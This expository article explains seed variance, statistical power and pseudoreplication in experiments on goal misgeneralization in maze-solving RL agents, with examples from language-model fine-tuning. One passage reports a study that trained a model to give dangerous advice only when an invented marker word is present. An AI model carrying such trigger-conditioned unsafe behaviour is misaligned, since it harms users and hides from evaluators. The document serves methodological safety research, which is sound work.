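# Seed variance and statistical power when comparing an agent's behavior across test conditions

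## Agents, training seeds and test conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training involves chance at many points, and the software produces this randomness with a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Agents trained by the same recipe from different seeds can behave differently, and seed variance is the extent of that difference.

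Seed variance complicates an experiment from AI safety research. To find out what goal an agent has picked up, researchers change one feature of its test environment, such as the color of an object, and watch whether the agent's behavior changes. If they train only a few agents, the effect they see may be specific to those agents and not appear in the next few they train. They may also miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists.

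### An agent in a maze

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran several such experiments on games from Procgen, a set of arcade-like video games in which a program generates each layout, called a level. One of the games is a maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later rebuilt the maze experiment and described its rules in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Levels differ in their walls, size (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares), background textures and the position of the goal object. The agent receives the screen as a 64 by 64 pixel image and picks one of four moves. An episode is one play-through, which ends when the agent reaches the goal object or after 500 steps.

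The reward is the number that the environment returns to the agent after each move. In the maze it is 10 for reaching the goal object, and the agent has no other source of reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights, its numerical parameters, so as to raise the expected discounted reward

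E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount rate, is a number just below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. The maze team set γ to 0.999. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps is then worth 9.8 at the start of the episode, and one that arrives after 200 steps is worth 8.2, so the best policy finds the object quickly.

The agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. By default, a training run covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and few laboratories repeat a run of that length a hundred times.

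### Why several goals can earn the same reward

Suppose the goal object in training is always a yellow line. One possible reward function gives a reward of 10 for reaching something yellow, and another gives 10 for reaching a line. Every training level contains a single object that is both, so the two functions give the same reward at every step of training. An agent that heads for yellow things and one that heads for lines earn identical scores, and more training on the same kind of level will never distinguish them.

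*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the unintended goal in such a pair a proxy goal, meaning a reward function that induces similar optimal behavior to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behavior in some new ones. The paper analyzes training in which situations that distinguish the two goals are rare, whereas in the maze they never occur.

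Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leaning toward some solutions over others, and on random effects such as the initial weights. Agents trained with the same recipe share the inductive biases, but the random effects differ each time, so the agents may end up with different goals.

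This literature uses "goal" in a weak sense. For Koch and colleagues, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the network represents the goal internally. Researchers have since settled on the term "goal misgeneralization" for when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended.

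### The yellow gem and the red line

In the 2021 version of the maze experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the 2022 revision, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and with Lauro Langosco as first author, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and tested in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, both randomly placed. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which Langosco and colleagues interpreted as generalization by color rather than shape.

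The game draws a picture of 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it before the agent receives it. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek inspected 100 randomly selected levels, they found that the shrinking erased line objects about half of the time and gems only about 20% of the time. The agent therefore probably had no visible red line to choose in many test episodes, and for this reason they call the original preference result "relatively weak".

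Even with perfect images, it would be unclear what population the 89% describes. It could be all the episodes that one trained agent would play in new mazes, in which case the sample size is 102. Or it could be all the agents that the same training procedure would produce, where the procedure is everything that stays fixed while the seed varies: algorithm, network, reward, training environment and length of training. The sample size is then the number of agents, and all 102 episodes could have come from just one. The same percentage can be cited for two different claims, "this agent prefers the gem" and "agents trained like this prefer the gem".

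### Where chance enters

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, meaning one complete training of an agent. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a study of agents with and without memory in small grid mazes, the seed fixes the agent's initial weights, the order in which it visits the training maps and the sampling of its actions during training. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work, it determines the initial weights and the training levels. In code, one seed usually initializes several random number generators. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short function that passes a single seed to Python and the numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch.

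| Source of randomness | Does the training seed fix it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights of the network | Yes |
| Training levels and their order | Yes, within the pool of levels that the procedure allows |
| Sampling of actions during training | Yes |
| Choice of past experience for each weight update | Yes, if the code seeds that generator as well |
| Small numerical differences between GPU computations | No |
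| Test levels | No, the experimenter chooses them |
| Sampling of actions during testing | No, although a separate seed can fix it |

According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning toolkit that includes the Procgen games, the lowest level number and the number of levels fully determine which levels are possible. If an experimenter keeps both settings constant, every agent has the same pool of levels, and the seed changes only which of those levels each agent encounters and when. The pool itself is part of the training procedure.

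People tend to forget that hardware can also make training runs differ. Many GPU operations do not return exactly the same result every time. Software can force most of them to, but the textbook's code includes a warning that this may slow training and may not cover every operation. Reveron-Fonseca, who worked on a single laptop processor without a GPU, could rerun a seed and get the same weights bit for bit. Not every laboratory will be able to do this, so a seed is best treated as a label for one draw of a training run, which a colleague elsewhere may not be able to reproduce.

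Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each source of randomness in training contributes to variation in an agent's final score. They first removed every source from the training of an agent that learns the Atari game Breakout, and five runs gave identical scores throughout. They then restored the sources one at a time, with five runs for each, and measured the spread of the final scores relative to their average. The relative spread was 44% with different initial weights, 17% with different exploratory actions, 7% with different draws of past experience, and 12% with only GPU arithmetic varying and every seed held constant. They also ran the unchanged deterministic code on two machines and got two different learning curves.

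They think such small differences grow because an agent's behavior determines what it sees next, and therefore what it learns from. Two agents that differ slightly early in training collect different experience and diverge. Five runs of one game are weak evidence for ranking the sources of variation, and the gap between initial weights and exploratory actions was not statistically significant. The GPU result is harder to dismiss, because the scores varied even though the random choices were the same in all five runs.

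### Averages, errors and detection

The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The standard deviation describes how far the numbers typically lie from the mean. Suppose five agents go to the gem first in 95, 90, 90, 85 and 50% of their episodes. Their mean is 82% and their standard deviation is about 18 percentage points, mostly because of the last agent.

The standard error describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with fresh observations. For independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. For the five invented agents, that is 18/√5, or about 8 points.

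A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate for large samples, and further for small ones. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a rate of 89% over 102 episodes has a standard error of about 3 points and an interval of roughly 83% to 95%. This calculation assumes the 102 episodes are independent, which is reasonable for a claim about one agent but doubtful for a claim about its training procedure.

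Two kinds of variance (the square of the standard deviation) are easy to confuse. Between-seed variance measures how much the true scores of agents from different seeds differ. Within-seed variance measures how much one agent's results differ from episode to episode. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, stresses keeping them separate, because experimenters can work out how many seeds a claim needs only from the spread across independent runs.

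A comparison can produce a false positive, which is finding a difference where none exists, or a false negative, which is missing a real one. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, so if two training procedures were equivalent, about five in every hundred experiments would still show a difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which Reveron-Fonseca adopts along with the 5% rate, and at that level an experimenter misses a real difference of that size one time in five. An experiment with ample power to detect a gap of 40 points may have almost none to detect a gap of 5. Power rises with the number of independent observations and falls as their spread grows.

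### From episodes to one number per agent

A test condition is a version of the test environment in which the experimenter has set a chosen feature to a chosen value. A yellow gem with a red line is one condition, and a yellow gem with a green line is another. The preference rate is the share of an agent's episodes in a condition in which it reaches one named object before the other. Write y = 1 for an episode in which the agent reaches the gem first and y = 0 for any other. For the agent from training seed s, in condition c, over n episodes, the preference rate is

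p(s, c) = (1/n) Σ y,

and the condition difference is that agent's rate in one condition minus its rate in another:

d(s) = p(s, 1) − p(s, 2).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent with a red, a green and a blue line in turn against the yellow gem, using the same 1,000 held-out levels for every agent. If an agent goes to the gem first in 870 of those levels when the line is red and in 410 when it is green, its preference rates are 0.87 and 0.41, and its condition difference is 0.46. Running another thousand episodes per condition would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be one value from one agent. A second value requires a second training run, which is why their scatter plots, drawn from a replication with more than 1,000 agents, show each agent as a single dot. Reusing the levels also helps, because a maze with the gem next to the starting square raises the rate in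 both conditions, and this effect largely cancels out of the difference.

The preference rate depends on whether undecided episodes count. An agent that reaches the gem first in 60 episodes, the line first in 20 and neither in the remaining 20 has a preference rate of 60% if all episodes count, as in the definition above, and 75% if the experimenter drops the undecided ones. The rebuilt maze mostly avoids this problem because it is small and has no dead ends, reaching either object ends the episode, and a trained agent reaches one in about four steps on average.

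By these definitions, the 89% is a preference rate in a single condition. Langosco and colleagues report 102 episodes for the gem and the line, and 114 for a test in another game where the agent could walk through the end wall. They state that the behavior is consistent across multiple seeds, but they do not report the number of seeds or a separate rate for each agent, so a reader cannot work out how far p(s, c) varies between training seeds.

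## How much agents from different seeds differ

Agents trained by the same procedure with different seeds can earn different amounts of reward in training. They can also earn the same reward in training and then behave differently in an environment that training did not cover. Learning curves, which plot an agent's score against the number of training steps, show differences in training reward. Differences in behavior outside training appear only when researchers test many agents in a changed environment, and these differences matter more for claims about goals. The early studies of seeds in reinforcement learning measured only scores.

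### Differences in training reward

In the mid-2010s, some reinforcement learning papers reported averages over fewer than five runs, or only the best few of a larger number. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading this can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of the algorithm that trained the maze agents. Only the seed differed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they came from different algorithms.

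Henderson and colleagues compared the groups with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. The t value is the difference between the group means divided by the standard error of that difference. For groups this small, a value beyond about 2.3 in either direction usually counts as a real difference. The p-value is the probability that two groups from the same population would differ by at least that much. They got t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both groups came from the same algorithm, but anyone who took them for two algorithms would have concluded that one was clearly better.

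The t-value and p-value are averages of tests made throughout training. A single test of the ten final scores would give a p-value below 0.001 for a t that large. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in almost any set of ten runs, the most lopsided splits will produce groups that differ a lot. The experiment therefore shows that comparing five runs with five others can be badly misleading, but not how often it is.

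The spread also depends on the algorithm and the task, so an experimenter can't assume that the between-seed variance of one procedure holds for another. Henderson and colleagues tested two algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and report a 95% confidence interval for the mean score of 2,854 to 3,076 with TRPO and 607 to 2,370 with deep deterministic policy gradient.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained ten seeds of each of three algorithms on five Atari games and had each trained agent play its game 100 times. In Seaquest, the ten agents of one algorithm all had similar, wide distributions of scores, so someone who sampled only a few scores from each might wrongly conclude that the agents differed. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when pooled across agents, so the seed had much to do with which cluster a score fell in. In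 Q*bert, one algorithm produced agents that each had two clusters of scores, and its mean score of 2,425 was among the scores those agents got least often.

An average preference rate of 50% across ten agents could mean that each agent chooses at random, or that five always go to the gem and five always go to the line.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They used small networks and the simulated robots and Atari games that were standard at the time, and their results are a poor guide to how much agents from different seeds differ in current systems. They also measured only how well the agents performed, so they provide no evidence about the agents' goals.

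### Choices that training never tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how models with equal scores can still differ. They study supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label y from an input x, such as a diagnosis from an image. Training looks for a predictor f with a low expected error, or risk, on the training distribution P:

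R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], for (x, y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Developers then check f on held-out examples from the same distribution. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on this check. Which one it does return depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

The equation x + y = 10 has the same problem. Both (3, 7) and (9, 1) solve it, so checking the sum can't distinguish them, but x − y is −4 for the first and 8 for the second.

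D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the image lacked, so the best possible predictor on the training data had to use them. If structural failure were the only problem, identically trained models would all fail in the same way, but underspecified models fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

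D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by varying choices that leave ordinary held-out performance unchanged, including the seed, and then running stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. In one type, the contrastive evaluation, the tester changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Comparing an agent's behavior across test conditions applies the same idea. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in all the deep learning applications they studied, which were computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. These results concern predictions, not goals, but the argument also applies to agents.

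Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected, but only in situations the agent has been in. No training maze contains both a yellow gem and a red line, so training never rewards the agent for choosing one over the other. In a maze with both, the network still outputs an action, but that action is a by-product of training on other mazes.

This lack of pressure allows agents to differ, but the inductive biases that all runs share may still push them toward the same untested choice. Measuring how much they agree requires an experiment with many seeds.

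### A hundred agents in a small maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran that experiment in a rebuilt maze, fixed at 5 by 5 squares. They redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colors because the original yellow line and yellow gem were slightly different shades. The small maze cut a training run to about 40 minutes on a GPU, so they could do 100 runs for each training setup. They trained every agent for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line, and changed only the seed between runs of the same setup.

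Each agent was evaluated in each test condition on its preference rate over the 1,000 held-out levels and its mean episode length, which measures whether it can still navigate. An agent that moves at random takes about 96 steps to reach an object, compared with about 4 for a trained one. Plotting the two measures against each other distinguishes agents that have the same preference rate for different reasons. An agent that goes to the gem half of the time in four steps can navigate but has no preference, whereas one that does so in 90 steps probably can't navigate. A change in preference rate is evidence of a changed goal only if the agent can still navigate.

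Mean episode length can mislead when an agent solves most levels and gets stuck in the rest, but this was rarely observed. A preference rate of 80% was treated as a full preference, since an agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other.

The first agent trained reproduced the published result, preferring the yellow gem to a red line. Most of the 100 agents in the full experiment did the same, although several had no preference and could still navigate well. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most still navigated competently. When the line was blue, some agents lost part of their ability to navigate.

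A researcher who had trained one agent and tested it with a green line could therefore have concluded that training produces agents that follow color or agents that follow shape, depending on the seed. The red-line results also help explain why Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behavior across seeds. Most agents agree when the line is red, so a handful of them will usually look consistent, but agents disagree when the line is green. Between-seed variance depends on the test condition, so a small variance in one condition doesn't guarantee a small variance in another.

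### The color-channel explanation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that the agents mostly ignore shape, even though they seem to respond to it when the line changes from red to green. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through any of these channels, and training does not favor a particular one.

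As a toy example, suppose an agent computes a × red + b × green for each object, where red and green are channel intensities from 0 to 1, and goes to the object with the higher value. Training on yellow objects requires only that a + b = 1.

| Weights | Yellow line or gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

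All three detectors are perfect in training, where only yellow objects appear. A detector that relies on green barely responds to a red line, so its agent goes to the yellow gem. The same agent is nearly indifferent between the gem and a green line. It would strictly prefer the green line only if its detector had a negative weight on red or some sensitivity to shape.

The colors in the original background textures are not spread evenly over the three channels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line together, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

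They then checked whether an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicts its choice between the yellow gem and a red line, as it should if reliance on the green channel drives both. A linear fit across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second. This supports the explanation, but they had expected a stronger relationship. Both tests include a red line, so an agent that avoided red lines for any other reason would score high on both. They did not look inside the networks to see which channel each agent used.

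One agent, Agent-8894, clearly does not fit. It prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and no choice of a and b gives this order. If an agent prefers the red line to the gem, then a is greater than 1, b is negative, and the green line must come last. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who name agents after their training seeds, suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape and have a weaker preference for green.

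They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel, and expected the agents to agree. But in a test with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the paper does not explain why. The toy detector may explain the split. Training on red fixes a at 1 but leaves b free, so yellow scores 1 + b, which is above or below red's score depending on the sign of b.

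Unlike the Atari results, these concern goals, at least in Koch and colleagues' weak sense. The goals are less natural than "yellow things" or "lines". For many of these agents, "things that are bright in the green channel" would predict behavior better, and an experimenter who thinks in human color categories would probably not test for that goal.

### Agents that appear once in 512 runs

The scatter plots contained a few agents far from all the others, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger group of 512 agents to look for more. They trained these agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the maximum value in all three color channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. Each agent was then tested on 11 different pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

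Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure color. Both had the same training as the other agents.

With 1,000 levels, the standard error of a preference rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a strong preference like Agent-439's is not due to the particular levels tested, though smaller oddities may be. For example, Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but these rates were all between 45% and 50%, and the authors attributed the cycle to statistical noise.

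The search for outliers applied several methods to 22 numbers per agent. Some agent will always be the most extreme on some measure, so the list of outliers is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Someone who trained ten agents would almost certainly have missed an oddity of this kind.

### Seed variation in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples or with rewards. Seeds matter at both stages, but most of the evidence is about accuracy.

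van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the initial weights and the way the training text was divided into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable. Of the 50 runs, only two, both at the largest size, fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had shown sudden spikes in training error.

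The models agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Models with similar accuracy can therefore get quite different questions right, as underspecification would predict.

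This study's tests of gender bias come closest to measuring goals, since they measure a tendency instead of a skill. Results varied widely between seeds, but the authors think this is due more to small or poorly made tests than to real differences between the models.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of five seeds of each model size from the same collection. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they started to use context, they became less alike, even though every model's predictions kept improving. The larger models then slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

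This suggests that larger models may vary less between seeds, at least in their predictions, but even the largest models here are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, but their training checkpoints are not public.

Large models can still vary widely between seeds when fine-tuned. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tried to raise accuracy by changing the data and training schedule. They then retrained one configuration of a model with about 35 billion parameters, changing only the seed, and its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had tested, so they withdrew five conclusions. The model always chose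 its most likely next token at test time, so the spread came from training.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7, and most of the spread comes from a single bad run. The researchers work for the company that develops the models, but the result undermines their own earlier findings, so it is hardly self-serving. One effect held up, a 6.9-point difference that they estimated from 15 separately trained models.

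The three models differed much more on some measures than on others, though none of these measures is evidence about their goals. All three reasoned in Greek, which may be because the fine-tuning examples were in Greek and pushed every run toward that language. The typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

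The work that comes closest to studying goals is *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to confine a 120-billion-parameter model's bad behavior to contexts containing an invented marker word. They first trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only when the marker is present. They then used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice when the marker was in the prompt, and checked whether the model also gave dangerous advice without it.

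Runs that differed only in their seed could start giving dangerous advice several hundred training steps apart, and some never started within the 2,000 steps of training. The paper cautions that its main plots hide this variation because they average over seeds. Suppose one run jumps from 0 to 90% dangerous answers at step 400, another does so at step 900, and a third never does. The average rises to 30%, then to 60%, and stays there, which looks like a gradual and partial change even though two runs changed suddenly and the third did not change at all.

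In a second experiment, the model also earned reward for following formatting instructions. This ability rose steadily in every run, so its average described the runs fairly. However, skills are not always more stable across seeds than undesirable tendencies. In the Greek study, accuracy varied between seeds, while the habit of reasoning in Greek was stable.

The runs that stayed safe may differ from the others in training reward rather than in how the model generalizes. O'Brien and colleagues stopped every run after the same number of steps, so a model that gives little dangerous advice without the marker may not have learned to give it with the marker either. They plot each run with and without the marker, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

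In a further test, the trained models were told that they were *not* in the marked mode, a prompt that training had not covered. One model gave dangerous advice and behaved badly on a set of general questions, another gave dangerous advice but behaved better on the general questions, and a third improved on both. The models' training differed only in the seed, so a researcher with just one of them would have reached one of three different conclusions about what it had learned from the marker.

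## What counts as an independent observation

A claim about one agent needs different evidence from a claim about its training procedure. Each new random maze adds information about the agent, so running more episodes is enough to support a claim about it. If the agent reaches the gem first in 89% of 1,000 new mazes, its true rate is very likely within 2 percentage points of that.

The claim about the procedure also covers agents that nobody has trained yet, so for this claim the 1,000 episodes from one agent count as a single observation. Even if only 6% of the procedure's agents preferred the gem, training one agent would produce a gem-preferring one 6% of the time, so a single such agent can't rule out that rate by the usual 5% standard. When several agents all behave the same way, the range of plausible rates narrows slowly. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*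 (2026) found the kind of generalization it was testing for in none of 30 training runs in one condition, and could conclude only that the true rate was below 10%, at 95% confidence.

Claims about individual agents can hold for every agent in an experiment even when the claim about the training procedure fails. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides, and they tested whether the content of that reasoning affects the decision. In one condition they cut the reasoning off halfway, and in another they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. They then calculated the gap between the two conditions, which is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed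 with the cut-off reasoning. A positive gap means that fewer decisions changed when the model had half of its own reasoning than when it had filler.

Three runs with the same reward and different seeds gave gaps of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each gap was statistically significant when tested on that model's own answers, so the claim about each model is sound. For a claim about the training procedure, though, each run is one observation, and the three gaps average 2.9 points with a standard error of 5.3, which doesn't establish an effect in either direction.

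Mendi and Bent also trained three models with a second reward that included a bonus for depending on the reasoning, and got gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. With only one run per reward, the bonus could have seemed to raise the gap by 18 points or lower it by about 5, depending on which runs they had. They therefore treat the training run, not the test item, as the unit for comparing rewards.

### Pseudoreplication

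The unit of replication is what an experimenter must repeat independently to test a claim. It is the episode for a claim about one agent and the training run for a claim about a training procedure. Pseudoreplication means counting correlated observations as if they were independent, such as treating many episodes of one agent as separate tests of its training procedure.

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used it for statistical tests of a treatment's effect when the experimenter had applied the treatment only once, or when the repeats depended on one another. For example, a researcher might fertilize one pond, leave another alone and take fifty water samples from each. The hundred samples can show that the two ponds differ, but any two ponds differ somewhat, so the researcher needs more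 ponds to tell whether fertilizer makes a difference. Hurlbert checked 176 published experiments and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

In a later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) names three common forms of the error, and each has a counterpart in experiments on agents.

| Form | In the field | With trained agents |
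|---|---|---|
| Simple | One plot per treatment, many samples from each | One training run per procedure, many episodes from each |
| Temporal | Samples from the same plot on different dates, counted as separate plots | Saved versions of one agent from different points in training, counted as separate agents |
| Sacrificial | Several plots per treatment, all their samples pooled | Several training runs per procedure, all their episodes pooled |

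Krishnamachari (2026) gives the same warning in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, using the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error because n is a million. The student has observed one experimental unit a million times, and the resulting confidence interval can be too narrow by a factor of more than ten. Krishnamachari recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions, reducing each independent run to one number, and doing the statistics on those numbers. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) follows this rule by treating the seed as the independent unit, however many interventions the researchers make on each network.

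The training run is not always the right unit, though. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trains models on long-term records of people and households, and uses these as its units because its claims are about them. It trains with five seeds but uses agreement between seeds only as a consistency check. Its intervals still allow for variation across both participants and seeds, because it resamples the two together.

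Some researchers reject the concept of pseudoreplication. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, experimental controls and statistical independence. Hurlbert, replying to critics about twenty years after his original paper, points out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests. One agent under two test conditions is arguably such a case. If chance decides whether each level contains a red or a green line, the agent's episodes provide a valid test of how the line's color affects that agent. The disagreement over the term matters less for claims about a training procedure, because anyone can calculate the error introduced by counting episodes instead of agents.

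### The variance of a mean over seeds and episodes

Suppose a training procedure produces two kinds of agent with equal probability. One kind always goes to the gem, and the other goes to it in 40% of its episodes, so the average preference rate is 0.7. Every agent's true rate is 0.3 away from that average, so the between-seed standard deviation is 0.3 and the between-seed variance, B, is 0.09. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0 for the first kind of agent and 0.24 for the second, so the average within-seed variance, W, is 0.12. An experimenter who doesn't know any of this trains 5 agents and runs each for 200 episodes on its own random levels.

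The outcome of episode i for agent s, coded as 1 or 0, is

y(s, i) = μ + a(s) + e(s, i),

where μ is the procedure's average preference rate, a(s) is the distance of this agent's true rate from that average, and e(s, i) is the chance deviation in this episode. The mean over k agents and m episodes each is then

ȳ = μ + (1/k) Σ a(s) + (1/(k × m)) ΣΣ e(s, i).

The average of n independent quantities has 1/n of their variance, and the variances of independent quantities add. The mean contains k independent values of a but k × m independent values of e, so

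Var(ȳ) = B/k + W/(k × m).

In the example, the first term is 0.09/5 = 0.018 and the second is 0.12/1,000 = 0.00012. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.135. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which running more episodes cannot reduce.

An experimenter who treats the 1,000 episodes as independent would calculate the variance of one outcome as 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, divide it by 1,000, and take the square root to get a standard error of 0.0145. The 0.21 correctly includes both B and W, but dividing all of it by 1,000 is a mistake because the experiment sampled the between-seed part only five times.

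The resulting interval, from 67% to 73%, is much too narrow, and it makes the evidence that the procedure's agents prefer the gem look stronger than it is. With the correct standard error, an interval of two standard errors on either side of 70% runs from about 43% to 97%, and with only five agents it should be wider still. The average of five agents will be about 40, 52, 64, 76, 88 or 100%, depending on how many of them always go to the gem, and none of these values is within 3 points of 70%. For this procedure, the supposed 95% interval would therefore contain the true average in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

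Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a more general version of the formula that applies to the score measuring how well a classifier separates two kinds of input. They assume nothing about the distribution across seeds beyond its mean and variance. A larger test set reduces only the measurement noise, so it cannot bring the total variance below the between-seed contribution.

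Their result also means that an experimenter doesn't need to estimate B and W separately, because the spread of the measured scores already includes both kinds of variance. It is enough to calculate one preference rate per agent, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide by √k.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how much two observations from the same group resemble each other. For episodes grouped by agent, it is the share of the total variance that lies between agents:

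ρ = B/(B + W).

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all agents have the same true rate, and 1 if each agent makes the same choice in all of its episodes but the choice differs between agents. In the example it is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43.

The design effect is the true variance of the mean divided by the variance that a researcher would calculate by treating every episode as independent:

[B/k + W/(k × m)] ÷ [(B + W)/(k × m)] = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

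With 200 episodes per agent, this is 1 + 199 × 0.43, or about 86. Dividing the 1,000 episodes by 86 gives an effective sample size of about 12. Twelve agents playing one episode each would therefore give about as precise an estimate of the procedure's average preference as these five agents do with 200 each.

| Episodes per agent (5 agents) | True standard error | Standard error if episodes were independent | Effective sample size |
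|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.065 | 10.3 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.0145 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 11.7 |

The effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, which is 11.7 here. The gap between the second and third columns also widens with more episodes, so the intervals are most misleading for the most heavily tested agents.

Even a small intraclass correlation matters when each agent runs many episodes. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 3 with 200 episodes per agent and 11 with 1,000.

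### Several checkpoints of one run

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at some point in training. If a researcher tests a maze agent after 8, 9 and 10 million training steps, the three preference rates show whether the preference drifted during that run. But they share the run's initial weights and nearly all of its experience, so they count as one observation about the training procedure. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore groups measurements from checkpoints, and from any further training that starts from them, by the original run.

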